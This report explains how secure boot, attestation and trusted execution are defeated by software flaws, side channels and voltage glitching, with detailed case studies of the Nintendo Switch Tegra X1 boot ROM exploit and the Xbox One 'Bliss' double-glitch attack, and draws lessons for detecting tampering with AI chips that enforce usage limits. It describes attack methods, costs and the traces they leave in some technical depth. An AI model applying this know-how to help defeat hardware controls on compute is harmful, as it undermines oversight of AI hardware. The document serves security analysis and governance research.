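# Physical and Fault-Injection Attacks on Secure Hardware, and What They Imply for Detecting Tampering with AI Chips

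## What secure hardware promises and how it is attacked

Secure hardware is computing equipment built to keep secrets and enforce rules even against the person who holds it. A games console runs only software that its maker has signed, and a server processor can hide a hospital's records from the cloud company that owns the server. An attacker may own the device, keep it for months and take it apart. Researchers and hobbyists have defeated the protections on many of these devices, and this history is relevant to newer proposals for AI chips that would enforce limits on their own use.

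### From power-on to a protected program

A secure chip starts up through a sequence called secure boot. It first runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the silicon. The boot ROM reads the chip's fuses, which are bits that can be written only once and that hold keys, settings and the lowest firmware version the chip may accept. It then loads the next piece of software from storage and checks the manufacturer's signature on it. If the signature is valid, that software runs and checks the stage after it, and so on up to the operating system.

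Each check depends on the ones before it, so the whole chain depends on the hardware, the first code and the fused secrets, which together form the root of trust. An attacker who takes over an early stage can switch off all the later checks. The version limit in the fuses blocks old, flawed releases, whose signatures remain mathematically valid.

In a server processor, the start-up sequence also prepares a trusted execution environment (TEE), commonly called a "secure enclave", a region meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Intel sells two kinds: SGX, which protects part of an application, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a small separate processor on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor,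 starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It generates a fresh encryption key for each protected virtual machine and loads the key into the memory controller. The hypervisor, the software the operator uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one server, cannot access the key. Data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in the memory chips outside it.

Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from replacing new encrypted data with old. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table, checked by the hardware, of who owns each page of memory. According to AMD's white paper on the design (2020), SEV-SNP is meant to guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page either gets the value it last wrote there or receives an error.

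### How a chip convinces someone far away

A customer at a distance cannot see whether a program really runs inside a TEE or whether the operator merely claims that it does. Attestation supplies the evidence, in the form of a signed statement by the chip about its identity and its software. In SEV-SNP the work begins while the virtual machine loads. The Secure Processor folds each page of memory into a running hash, a short fingerprint of everything loaded so far:

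new fingerprint = SHA-384(old fingerprint, hash of the page, its address, its type, its access permissions)

Changing one byte of the pages, or the order in which they are loaded, changes the final fingerprint. The running virtual machine can request a report of about one kilobyte, which contains this fingerprint, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses. The verifier, the party checking the report, sends a random number in advance for those 64 bytes, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The Secure Processor signs the report with its attestation key, which it derives from the fused secrets and the firmware versions. The key is therefore different for each chip and changes when the firmware is updated.

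The verifier then checks the chain of signatures back to AMD's root key. The root key signs an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip, and the chip's key signs the report. A careful verifier also checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate, requires a minimum firmware version, and compares the fingerprint with one it computed beforehand. Asad and colleagues note that a good report identifies the program that was loaded, but does not show whether the program has bugs or was subverted after launch.

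Concluding from a valid signature that a genuine chip made the report also assumes that the attestation key has never left the chip. Anyone who copies the key can use an ordinary computer to sign false reports that pass the signature check.

### Three families of attack

Some attacks exploit ordinary software flaws in the root of trust. Boot ROM and early firmware can contain bugs, such as copying more data into a buffer than it can hold. These bugs matter more than they would in an application because the code runs before most other protections are in place. Attackers have also combined several flaws, as in a software-only attack, cited by Asad and colleagues, that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

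Side-channel attacks read a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as its timing, power use or memory traffic, without interfering with the computation itself. For example, Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on its memory encryption scheme that the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic over time can therefore learn secrets without breaking the cipher, by building a dictionary for each 16-byte block that matches encrypted values to guesses about their contents.

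Fault injection disturbs the chip so that it computes wrongly at a moment useful to the attacker. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods: disturbances of the supply voltage or the clock, electromagnetic pulses and laser light. The effect of a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage, follows from how digital circuits keep time.

A processor consists of registers, which store bits, with logic circuits between them. At each tick of the clock the registers capture whatever the logic has produced. Signals take time to pass through the logic, so the designer must choose a clock period that satisfies an inequality:

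clock period > register delay + longest delay through the logic + setup time − clock skew

Setup time is how long a register's input must hold steady before the clock tick. Clock skew is the difference between the times at which the tick reaches two registers. Signals take longer to pass through the logic when the supply voltage falls, because transistors drive their outputs more weakly, and the delay rises steeply as the voltage nears the threshold at which transistors barely switch on. During a sharp dip, the slowest signals arrive after the tick, so the register captures a stale or half-settled value. The voltage then recovers, and the processor continues with a wrong bit.

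A wrong bit in an instruction can turn one operation into another, or into one that does nothing, so that the processor effectively skips a step. A wrong bit in data can change the result of a comparison. During secure boot, the code compares a signature with the expected value and jumps to a halt if they differ. If a glitch removes the jump, unsigned software runs even though the signature check was written correctly. As Liu and colleagues point out, fault injection needs no existing software bug.

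Programmers can make fault attacks harder. Liu and colleagues start with a routine that checks a PIN and returns 0 or 1, which differ by a single bit. They replace these values with two bytes that differ in all eight bits, so a single flip can no longer turn a refusal into an acceptance. Other defences repeat the check or read sensitive bits several times, which slows the program. Strong protection against software attacks does not imply strong protection against faults. In her master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) tested an architecture whose hardware checks every use of a memory pointer, but whose designers exclude physical attacks from their threat model. In an emulator, each of the four attacks she tried needed only one or two precisely placed faults. Real equipment is less precise, so these counts are a lower bound.

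Most attempts to inject a fault fail. Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GlitchLab* that too weak a disturbance changes nothing, too strong a disturbance resets the device, and the useful region between them is often small and irregular. Liu and colleagues list success rates of 1.4 percent for voltage and clock glitches and close to 100 percent for lasers, each from a published experiment on a particular target. But a low success rate gives little protection if the attacker can restart the device at will. In their illustration, an attack that works once in a thousand tries, repeated a thousand times a minute, succeeds after one minute on average.

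Attacks also differ in how far the attacker must go into the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through its connections or through fields that pass in and out of it, though it may still require soldering on the circuit board. A semi-invasive attack opens the package to expose the silicon but makes no electrical contact with the circuits. Laser fault injection is the usual example. An invasive attack touches the circuits, for instance with microscopic probes or an ion beam that cuts and rejoins wires. The boundaries are loose in practice. Hossain and colleagues, for example, count lasers among the invasive techniques.

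### What Intel and AMD exclude

A threat model is a designer's statement of which attackers a product should withstand. AMD's 2020 model included a thief who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. It excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine, which AMD called "very complex" and said require local access and resources. Intel makes a similar distinction in a table of protections. Its memory protection covers confidentiality, integrity and the replay of old data when the attack comes from software. When the attack is physical, it protects confidentiality only partially. It protects integrity partially in one operating mode and not at all in the other, and it does not prevent replay in either mode.

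The companies have kept these exclusions. Researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer, which is a device inserted between processor and memory. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would provide no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel left its earlier exclusion unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025).

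Vendors treat many side channels similarly. *TDXRay* (2026) showed that a malicious cloud host could infer data from a protected machine's pattern of memory use. In response, Intel referred customers to defensive programming inside the TEE, and AMD classed the techniques as known and out of scope.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a customer worried about hackers or a dishonest administrator, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. Asad and colleagues point out that this customer, somewhat oddly, trusts the company to protect the hardware but not to run the software. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and notes that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control.

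That advice stops working when the owner is the suspect, because a certificate that names the owner then only confirms that the suspect has the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. The industry's stated goal gives this objection some support. According to Bertani et al. in *Confidential Computing*, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, includes a platform's owner among those who should be kept from the data. But the goal is only that an attack not be "economically or logically viable", so whether a system meets it depends largely on what an attack costs.

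A vendor may still fix a vulnerability that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025. However, a party that relies on the chip to stay secure against its owner has no promise of such a fix.

### Silent enforcement

Attestation gives a distant party something to check. A chip can also enforce a rule locally without reporting to anyone, which this report calls silent enforcement. For example, an AI accelerator's firmware could block connections to more than a fixed number of other accelerators, so that buyers cannot assemble a very large training cluster. It would do this without notifying the maker or a government.

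Suppose a buyer finds a way to skip the count. The larger cluster works, and outsiders see no change because they received no reports before the break either. The buyer doesn't need to forge evidence or steal an attestation key.

### Six questions about any break

Breaks of consoles, servers and accelerators are hard to compare as stories. Six questions put them on the same footing.

1. What access did the attacker need? The answer may be a network connection, an external port, the circuit board or the bare silicon. Some attacks need administrator rights as well as physical access, and an owner normally has both.

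2. What did it cost? Liu and colleagues estimate equipment prices of $50 to $600 for voltage and clock glitching, $4,000 to more than $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and $500 to more than $50,000 for lasers. These figures leave out expert labour, which can be far greater for the first success than for a repetition.

3. What did the attacker gain? Running unsigned code until the next restart is a smaller prize than reading out a permanent secret.

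4. Does the break affect one device or a whole model? A boot ROM flaw is present in every unit with that ROM, but someone may have to carry out the attack on each one. A stolen attestation key belongs to a single processor and can do wider damage. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains why in the case of SGX: a verifier cannot tell whether a compromised key signed a report, so one physical attack can undermine trust in many machines, a pattern known as "break once, run everywhere".

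5. Can the maker repair it? An update can correct firmware. A flaw in boot ROM usually means new silicon, and a leaked key has to be revoked, which requires that somebody first learn of the leak.

6. What trace does it leave? An inspector with the device on a bench and a verifier at the far end of a network look for different things. A voltage glitch aims at a passing error without permanent damage, so the chip itself may look and behave as new, while solder marks may remain on the board around it. The remote verifier sees neither the chip nor the board, and has only what the device sends.

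## The Tegra X1 boot ROM flaw in the Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch, a games console, in March 2017. Its main chip is the Tegra X1, which Nvidia designed and also used in its own Shield TV box. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin, a member of the console-hacking group ReSwitched, disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM under the name Fusée Gelée. Anyone who could connect a USB cable to a Switch as it started up could use the flaw to run any program on it.

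Nintendo had put effort into securing the layers above the boot ROM. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) describes a small operating-system kernel, isolated services, and a separate secure processor mode where Nintendo kept keys to protect them even if an attacker took over the kernel. All of these protections depend on the boot ROM, which runs first.

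### A status request that copied too much

The Tegra boot ROM has a recovery mode that lets a factory or repair shop load software over USB when the copy in the device's storage is damaged. Every device with the chip has this mode, including those sold to consumers. To stop owners from misusing it, the boot ROM accepts recovery commands only if they have a valid signature. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reconstructed this part of the code and found that an attacker could take over the chip before it checked the signature.

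The boot ROM received a complete recovery command and the program that came with it before checking the signature. A large region of memory therefore briefly held unverified data chosen by an attacker. This was harmless by itself, because the chip would not run the program until the check succeeded.

The serious error was in the handling of ordinary USB housekeeping. The computer at the other end of the cable can request a device's status, and its request includes the largest number of bytes it will accept. The device should respond with whichever amount is smaller:

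bytes copied = min(bytes requested, bytes available)

A status reply is two bytes long. For three kinds of request, however, the boot ROM used a different rule:

bytes copied = bytes requested

The field for the requested length has 16 bits, so a computer could request up to 2¹⁶ − 1, or 65,535, bytes.

Before sending a reply, the boot ROM copied it into a short buffer. An oversized copy read past the two status bytes into neighbouring memory, which held the attacker's unverified program. It also wrote past the end of the buffer and over the memory beyond it, including the stack, where a program stores the address to return to when a subroutine finishes. The attacker's data replaced that address, so when the current subroutine ended, the processor jumped to the attacker's program.

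Modern operating systems make such attacks harder. They place marker values beside return addresses to detect overwriting, prevent code from running in memory meant for data, and load programs at unpredictable addresses. The boot ROM had none of these protections. Temkin suggests this may have been to keep the code simple and save scarce memory.

The attacker's program also started before the boot ROM had blocked access to its own code and the keys in the fuses, as it normally does before other software runs, so the program could read both. The attacker did not have to forge a signature or break any cryptography, because the processor ran the program before checking a signature.

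### From a laboratory glitch to a USB cable

The lock-outs also kept the boot ROM's code secret by preventing ordinary software on the console from reading it. Researchers had to obtain a copy before they could look for mistakes in the code.

Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues got their copy of the boot ROM by voltage glitching. In January 2018 another group, fail0verflow, had shown a Switch running fail0verflow's code from power-on, which suggested that the group had read the boot ROM. Nvidia sold a development kit with the same chip. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues expected the kit to contain the same boot ROM, so they glitched it and read out the code. They then began writing an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, and planned to feed it large numbers of random inputs over a long period. But they found the USB error during a quick audit, before the emulator was complete.

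The speakers at a June 2018 talk also had to extract components of the system by voltage glitching before they could analyse them, according to the talk's announcement, Chaos Computer Club Cologne's *OpenChaos am Donnerstag, 28. Juni* (2018). They found the bug about 30 minutes before others published it, according to the description of the recording (Galauner, *Glitching the Switch*).

The glitch was therefore a research tool, whereas on the Xbox One the glitch is itself the attack on the console. Researchers had to glitch a commercially available circuit board successfully only once to read the code for every console with that ROM. They then studied the code, and the finished exploit needed a cable and a computer.

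Attackers also compromised the chip without glitching. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, a hacker known as plutooo recalls extracting the chip's main boot key in 2017 with a colleague. They used a different boot ROM bug, in the code that wakes the console from sleep, which they reached through a chain of software attacks that started in the console's web browser. Temkin worked from a copy of the boot ROM extracted from a Tegra X1, and her report does not explain how it was extracted. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that glitching gave at least two teams access to code containing an elementary mistake that had been protected by secrecy.

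Once several groups could read the code, they soon found the flaw. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a community catalogue, dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow first, followed by ReSwitched, three other named individuals or teams and "many others", all working independently. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the bug was so obvious that someone was bound to release it. The group had reported the bug to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and had given 90 days' notice before publication. The notice period was due to end on 25 April 2018, but someone else published the bug on 23 April.

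Temkin had planned to publish on 15 June. Her report cites Team Xecuter, a group that said it would sell a Switch exploit, as a reason not to wait longer. According to *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, she told the Register that her agreement with Nvidia allowed earlier publication if another group disclosed the flaw, and that one now had. She preferred to inform the public once malicious actors could also study the exploit.

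Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues recommend that designers protect against cheap glitching and consider encrypting the boot ROM's contents. They accept that a well-equipped attacker could still open the chip and use a laser, but they want no easier attack to remain.

### Why Nintendo could not repair consoles it had sold

Nvidia had provided a way for a factory to correct small mistakes in the boot ROM without waiting for a new chip. Certain fuses hold "ipatches", each of which gives the processor a different instruction to execute at a chosen place in the boot ROM. The original code stays in the silicon.

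The ipatch mechanism could not fix Switches that had already been sold. At the end of manufacture, the factory burns a production fuse, which marks the chip as ready for sale and permanently blocks access to the fuses that hold the ipatches. Temkin therefore proposed no solution for devices in consumers' hands, but recommended new ipatches or a corrected boot ROM for devices not yet made.

Leaving those fuses open would let an attacker who took over later software write a boot ROM patch that permanently removes the signature check. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch to illustrate the general problem that making a root of trust unchangeable keeps attackers from altering it but also prevents the maker from correcting it.

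In April 2018, Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* reported that 14.8 million consoles had already shipped. In July, TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of vulnerable units at nearly 20 million, based on a forum user's count. TechRadar added that the flaw threatened only consoles without version 5 of the system software. That must be wrong, because the boot ROM runs before the system software and no update changes it. Temkin describes the flaw as independent of the software on the device.

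She believed that the flaw affected all Tegra chips released before the Tegra X2. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, refers only to some Tegra mobile processors released before 2016. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) listed three of the company's lines of computer modules as possibly affected. It announced no plans for action, noting that the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot.

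### What an attacker needed and gained

The attacker needed to have the console in hand as it started, with access to its USB port and a way to force it into recovery mode. An owner could easily meet these conditions, but the attack did not work over a network. It required no password, administrator rights or existing flaw in Nintendo's software.

ReSwitched and fail0verflow both released working exploit code in April 2018. After that, the attack cost almost nothing and required no soldering and little skill. Attackers no longer had to obtain and understand the boot ROM themselves, which had been the hard part.

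The attacker gained the highest level of privilege, but only until the console restarted. To regain control, the attacker had to run the USB exploit again at each start, which phone hackers call a tethered jailbreak. fail0verflow reported that the exploit could also extract every cryptographic key on the device, and a copied key stays useful after the console is off. Two of the system's root secrets differed from one console to the next, but Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that the start-up software combined them with data in storage to produce static keys that the later stages relied on.

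The flaw affected a whole model, but each device had to be attacked separately. A secret stolen from one Switch did not make another Switch run unsigned code. Each owner had to connect a cable, but with public software that was a small obstacle. The exploit could also be adapted to other products. In *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit*, console security researcher Yifan Lu describes adapting the public tools to an Nvidia Shield TV that he had accidentally disabled. He used them to switch off the signature check in its recovery mode and restore the original software, a repair that otherwise required the manufacturer's key.

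### Attempts to secure the console again

Nintendo could not correct the old boot ROM with an update, but it tried to make control of the boot ROM less useful to attackers. The Tegra X1 contains a smaller, separate security processor called TSEC, with its own protected memory and signature checks. In November 2018 Nintendo released system version 6.2.0, which used TSEC to interrupt the normal start-up sequence. TSEC halted the main boot processor, decrypted the next stage with new keys and restarted the processor from a clean state. If this had worked, earlier tampering would no longer have mattered.

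Attackers could not alter TSEC's program without Nvidia's signing key, and they could not leave it out, because it produced the keys that the new system software needed. But they still controlled the processor that started before TSEC. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues describe using that processor to change how TSEC's memory addresses mapped to physical memory. TSEC then read and wrote pages that the attackers controlled, and produced the keys without taking over the start-up.

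Nintendo responded in version 7.0.0 by having TSEC bypass the address mapping, and changed the keys again. The developers of Atmosphère, an unofficial replacement for much of the Switch's system software, also got around this by running Nintendo's TSEC program unmodified and giving it a replacement boot stage with a forged authentication code. The forgery was possible because TSEC used a symmetric method, in which the same secret key creates and checks a code. With an ordinary digital signature, the key that checks a signature cannot create one.

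Old signed programs caused a further problem. According to Switchbrew, an early TSEC program had flaws, and its signature could not be revoked without a hardware revision. An attacker could therefore keep loading the flawed version after Nintendo released a better one.

Later, plutooo extracted TSEC's root keys by combining the USB exploit with a fault attack. The main processor can adjust its own supply voltage to save power, so code running on it can also lower the voltage too far. At the lower voltage, the chip kept running, but TSEC made mistakes when encrypting data with AES, a standard cipher. The 128-bit version of AES has ten rounds, and a wrong bit in one of the last two produces an output that is possible with only some values of the final round's key. More faulty outputs narrow these to a single value, from which an attacker can calculate the original key. A few thousand faulty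 outputs were enough for plutooo, who analysed them with a script Lu had written for an attack on the PlayStation Vita. One of the published key fingerprints is labelled as Nvidia's signing key for TSEC code.

This fault attack required no equipment on the circuit board, because the boot ROM exploit had already given the attacker control of the voltage. The firmware updates still forced hackers to find new keys before they could use new system software. Finding them took time and specialist work. However, Nintendo had built the new protection on a device whose boot ROM anyone with a cable could still exploit.

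New consoles were easier to fix. In July 2018, the Switch hacker SciresM reported that some units in shops no longer had the flaw, and thought the factory had probably updated their ipatches (Engadget, *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units*, 2018). Those units came with system version 4.1.0, which had a different flaw, called déjà vu, in the way the console went to sleep. Déjà vu was in Nintendo's software, so an update could repair it, and Switchbrew lists version 8.0.0 as the complete fix.

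Nintendo then moved to a revised chip, code-named Mariko, whose boot ROM handles the USB requests correctly. According to Switchbrew, the revision also fixed several other hardware flaws, including weaknesses in how the chip saved its secrets during sleep.

After the revised chip closed the USB route, sellers of modchips turned to glitching. A modchip is a small circuit board soldered into a console to defeat its protections. In 2020 Team Xecuter began selling modchips for the revised Switch and the smaller Switch Lite. They glitch the processor's supply voltage during start-up and retry automatically when a glitch fails. US prosecutors charged three people linked to the group that October, but other makers later offered cheaper designs. Most public descriptions of these products come from sellers and hobbyists, so claims about their reliability deserve caution.

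Glitching had been a method for reading the boot ROM, and the modchips made it part of a product. Buyers of revised consoles needed extra hardware and either soldering skill or a paid installer, none of which owners of an early Switch needed.

### What an examiner could find

An examiner with physical access to a Switch can fairly easily determine whether it has the USB flaw. The model number distinguishes the revised consoles from the originals. Among the originals, the serial number gives a clue. KitGuru reported in 2018 that hobbyists were compiling lists of patched units, but those early lists were based on a handful of consoles. A direct test is better, because a correct boot ROM sends two bytes in response to a status request and a vulnerable one sends many more.

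None of this shows whether anyone has used the flaw. The exploit runs in temporary memory, which is lost when the power goes off, and it does not have to burn a fuse, alter the silicon or write to the console's built-in storage. The group fail0verflow started the Linux operating system over USB and could keep Linux's files on a removable card. The next normal start ran Nintendo's unchanged system. The group called such use "completely undetectable to existing software", provided nobody changed the built-in storage.

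That is the developers' own claim, and it concerns detection by software on the console in 2018, not by a forensic laboratory. But the way the attack works gives good reason to think a laboratory would find nothing either. The chip would look ordinary under a microscope because the attack does not damage or rewire anything. A byte-by-byte comparison of the storage would show only what Nintendo had installed, since copying a key leaves no mark on the device.

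Many users were less careful, or had no reason to hide what they did. An examiner might find unofficial system software, pirated games or altered files in the built-in storage, or a memory card still in its slot. A console seized while running could have unauthorised code in its memory. Scratches around a connector or signs that someone had opened the case would be weaker evidence, since an ordinary repair can cause them. Nintendo also banned some modified consoles from its online service.

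Altered files would show that someone had tampered with the console, but their absence would be only weak evidence that no one had, because an owner could have run unsigned software every day for a year, then removed the card and switched the console off. A console that stayed offline gave no outside sign that the signature check had failed.

A glitching modchip is much easier to find, because its circuit board and wires stay inside the case. Even if the owner removes them before an inspection, solder marks may remain. Attackers could still compromise the revised console after Nintendo corrected the boot ROM, but they had to use a method that can leave physical evidence.

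## Two voltage glitches against the Xbox One

Glitching had already defeated the security of Microsoft's previous console, the Xbox 360. In 2011 a hacker called GliGli found that a very short pulse on the reset line of its processor made the processor compute wrongly instead of restarting. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account, describes slowing the processor and sending the pulse while the start-up code compared the hash of the next program with a stored value. The code then accepted a program it should have rejected. About one try in four worked, and the console could restart until one did. Later tests in Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* found that the pulse disturbed an arithmetic instruction near the comparison, not the comparison itself, and set a register to zero, which the code treated as "no difference". Giller's *Implementing Electrical Glitching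 Attacks* (2015) listed the exposed connections that made this easy: one slowed the processor, one reset it, and others carried diagnostic codes that identified the current start-up step.

### Defences in the 2013 console

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, on the assumption that attackers would own the console and open it. Chen (2019), one of the engineers behind the console's security, said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the design trusted nothing read from flash storage, the hard drive or even main memory. Weston (2018), in the Microsoft slides *Hardening With Hardware*, quoted the old rule that a computer in an attacker's hands is no longer yours, and added, "We aspire to do more". Intel and AMD exclude many attacks that require physical access from their threat models for server processors.

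The console's main chip, which Microsoft designed with AMD, contains a small Platform Security Processor that starts before the main cores and loads, decrypts and checks the software they will run. Markus Gaasedelen's attack targeted this processor's boot ROM because it was the only layer that updates could not change, according to *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), RE//verse's announcement of his conference talk. Microsoft had signed and protected each later layer separately and tied it to changing keys, so breaking one version did not help an attacker decrypt or run the next.

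Microsoft kept that code short and reviewed it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 64 kilobytes, about 19 of them executable. According to mike_hearn, a forum user who summarised the talk, outsiders could study the code only after somebody read the bits off the silicon with an electron microscope, and it turned out to contain no bugs. On the Switch, by contrast, several teams found Fusée Gelée soon after they could read the boot ROM.

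Microsoft also prepared for glitches. The next program needed two valid signatures, made with different methods, and error-correcting bits protected each instruction as the processor fetched it. The console had no usable debugging port, and fuses switched off the diagnostic codes. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's detailed retelling of the talk, adds that attackers had no reset pin to pulse and no way to slow the clock. It also describes 13 checkpoints where the boot ROM updated a running hash of its progress and halted if a step was missing or out of order.

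A circuit called a memory protection unit (MPU) divided the boot ROM's memory into 12 regions and limited which addresses a program could read, write or execute. Much of the boot ROM ran as unprivileged code, confined to the region its current task needed. An attacker who took over the code that reads flash storage would therefore control only that code.

### Random delays

A glitch has to coincide with a particular instruction. If the boot ROM always took the same time to reach that instruction, an attacker could find the right moment by trial and error and reuse it at every boot. Microsoft therefore added 37 pauses of random length. The CyberSec Guru reports that about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions executed during this stage only added delay.

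The uncertainty grows as the pauses accumulate. If they are independent and the length of each has a standard deviation σ, then after n pauses:

standard deviation of the arrival time = σ × √n

However, only the pauses between the attacker's reference signal and the target matter. An attacker who measures from a signal just before the target, instead of from power-on, can ignore all the pauses before that signal.

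Gaasedelen therefore looked for electrical signals that showed how far the boot ROM had run. He started in early 2024 and, according to The CyberSec Guru, had never glitched hardware before. He found a faint change on a pin shortly before the boot ROM checked the fuse that disabled the diagnostic codes. A glitch at that moment made the processor ignore the fuse. The codes reappeared, and he could use them to follow the boot ROM's progress.

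This preliminary glitch helped him develop the attack but is not one of the two in the finished version. It is also the part that Torus reproduced in *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, which describes getting the diagnostic codes back on another console with improvised equipment.

The finished attack needed a more precise timing reference. Gaasedelen found one in the tiny voltage dips that occurred when the chip read certain fuses early in the boot ROM's execution. The time from those dips to his first target varied so little that the random pauses no longer protected the target.

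### How the two glitches work together

Gaasedelen first found a way to divert the processor. The boot ROM copies the header of the next program from flash storage into its own memory before it checks the signatures, and the console's owner can write anything to that storage. The copying routine uses the processor's registers to carry the data. When it finishes, it should restore the registers' earlier contents, including the address where the processor will continue. A glitch during this step leaves the attacker's data in the registers, so the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose.

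Fusée Gelée also replaced a return address with an attacker's data, but it relied on a programming mistake. The Xbox One's program was correct, and the glitches made the processor execute it incorrectly.

The MPU still confined the diverted processor, so Gaasedelen added an earlier glitch. During start-up, a loop sets the limits of the 12 memory regions, and then an instruction turns the protection on. The earlier glitch makes the processor leave the loop too soon and skip that instruction, so all of the security processor's memory becomes readable, writable and executable.

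In the finished attack, called Bliss, the first glitch disables the MPU and the second makes the processor jump to the header, which now runs as a program. That program starts without special privileges, but it can overwrite register values that the boot ROM's privileged code saved earlier. When the processor reloads those values, the attacker gains full control.

According to Semiconductor Engineering, the attack happens before the boot ROM derives its keys or enforces the signatures, so requiring two signatures did not help. The attacker can decrypt and change every later stage of the firmware. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report that unsigned code can run at every level, including the hypervisor and the operating system.

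### How many attempts the attack takes

Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1 percent. Both have to work during the same start, so the chance per attempt is:

p = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

An attacker who keeps restarting the console needs on average 10,000 attempts. Stopping at exactly 10,000 would still leave a 37 percent chance of having failed every time. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

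P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting P to 0.95 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 attempts.

By the same formula, an attacker would have needed about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success if the second glitch alone had been enough. Having to disable the MPU first multiplied that number by 100. On the Xbox 360, where one attempt in four succeeded, 11 attempts gave the same chance.

The CyberSec Guru says that Bliss succeeds within one to 30 minutes. That fits the calculation if the equipment makes about 1,000 attempts a minute, or if careful tuning has raised the success rate above 1 percent. At 1,000 attempts a minute, a third obstacle of the same difficulty would have meant about 3 million attempts, or 50 hours. That would be too slow for a product aimed at people who want to play games, but an attacker who needs to get in only once could wait two days.

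These figures are based on a constant chance of success per attempt. Torus found that the best moment for the preliminary glitch seemed to shift with temperature, so a setup with poor temperature control may succeed less often.

They also assume that the attacker already knows when and how strongly to disturb the voltage. Gaasedelen needed millions of restarts to find this out. An attacker has to try a setting a few hundred times to tell whether it works 1 percent of the time or not at all. Testing 10,000 settings 300 times each, for example, would take 3 million restarts. Switching off the MPU also changed the timing of the second glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for the right timing again. The CyberSec Guru reports that the repeated restarts wore out several of his storage chips.

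Later attackers can start from his results but still have work to do. Torus had the recording of the talk and leaked circuit diagrams, but spent one to two weeks on a single fault in the timing signal.

### Which consoles are affected, and what Microsoft can do

Gaasedelen said that the attack works only on the original "fat" Xbox One from 2013, according to KitGuru. The later Xbox One S, Xbox One X and Xbox Series consoles are not affected. Weston's slides list glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X. Some original consoles may also be protected, because The CyberSec Guru says that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled on-chip monitors that detect sudden voltage drops. A commenter in crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls from the talk that this technology was not fully debugged when the first units shipped. Gaasedelen suspects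 that an attacker could glitch the code that evaluates the monitors, but he has not demonstrated it.

Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles, but it still controls the online service. mike_hearn thinks Microsoft's servers could recognise a 2013 console and apply extra checks, but that attackers who control the whole machine would keep finding ways around them. A console that never connects would escape these checks.

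The attack affects a whole production run, but an attacker has to open each console, solder to it and repeat the glitches at every start. Unsigned code runs only until the next restart, but copied fuse contents and decrypted firmware remain useful afterwards. Gaasedelen needed measuring instruments and about two years to develop the attack. According to The CyberSec Guru, repeating it takes only a microcontroller, a few other cheap parts and basic soldering skills.

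TechSpot mentions speculation that developers will turn Bliss into a modchip. The Xbox 360's history suggests how much easier such an attack can become to use. Positive Labs recounts that for almost six years, owners of modified consoles often waited several minutes for a successful start. Hobbyists later reduced the wait to almost nothing on some models. They then eliminated the modchip by reprogramming a controller already in the console, so only a little wiring had to be added.

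### Marks on the circuit board

An inspector who opens a console prepared for Bliss should be able to see the alterations. The attacker removes some of the small capacitors beneath the main chip because they release stored charge when the voltage falls, which would smooth out the glitch. Torus also soldered transistors to the emptied pads and ran wires to other points on the board. The CyberSec Guru says the finished attack needs only three or four wires, but it still requires removing a few capacitors.

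An owner could detach the wires and fit new capacitors before an inspection. Because the glitches leave the chip intact, the only sign might then be reworked solder joints, which an ordinary repair could also explain.

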